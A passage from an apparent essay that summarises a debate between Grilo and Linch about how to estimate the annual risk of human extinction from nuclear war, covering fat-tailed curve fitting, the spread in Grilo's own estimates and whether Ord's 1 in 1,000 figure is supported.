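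Grilo reasonably answered that his method would not have dismissed the height in the example, because he had fitted his curve only to the most extreme years and the 33rd tallest person on record was 242 centimetres tall. He also thought this kind of curve overstated the risk of extinction. It treats a hundredfold step from 80 million deaths to eight billion as just as likely as another hundredfold step to 800 billion, which is more people than exist.

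Even so, Grilo's own estimates varied widely. He first put the annual risk of nuclear extinction at about 6 in a trillion, but later in the exchange he put it at 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰, about 93 times as high. If one careful person's estimates can differ that much, a figure of 6 in a trillion implies far more confidence than the method can support.

Linch did not defend Ord's 1 in 1,000 either, and admitted finding no satisfactory model. The mixture calculation doesn't support Ord's figure, because someone who gives his model 1% weight gets an estimate a hundred times lower. To reach even 1 in 2,000, they would have to give it about 50% weight.
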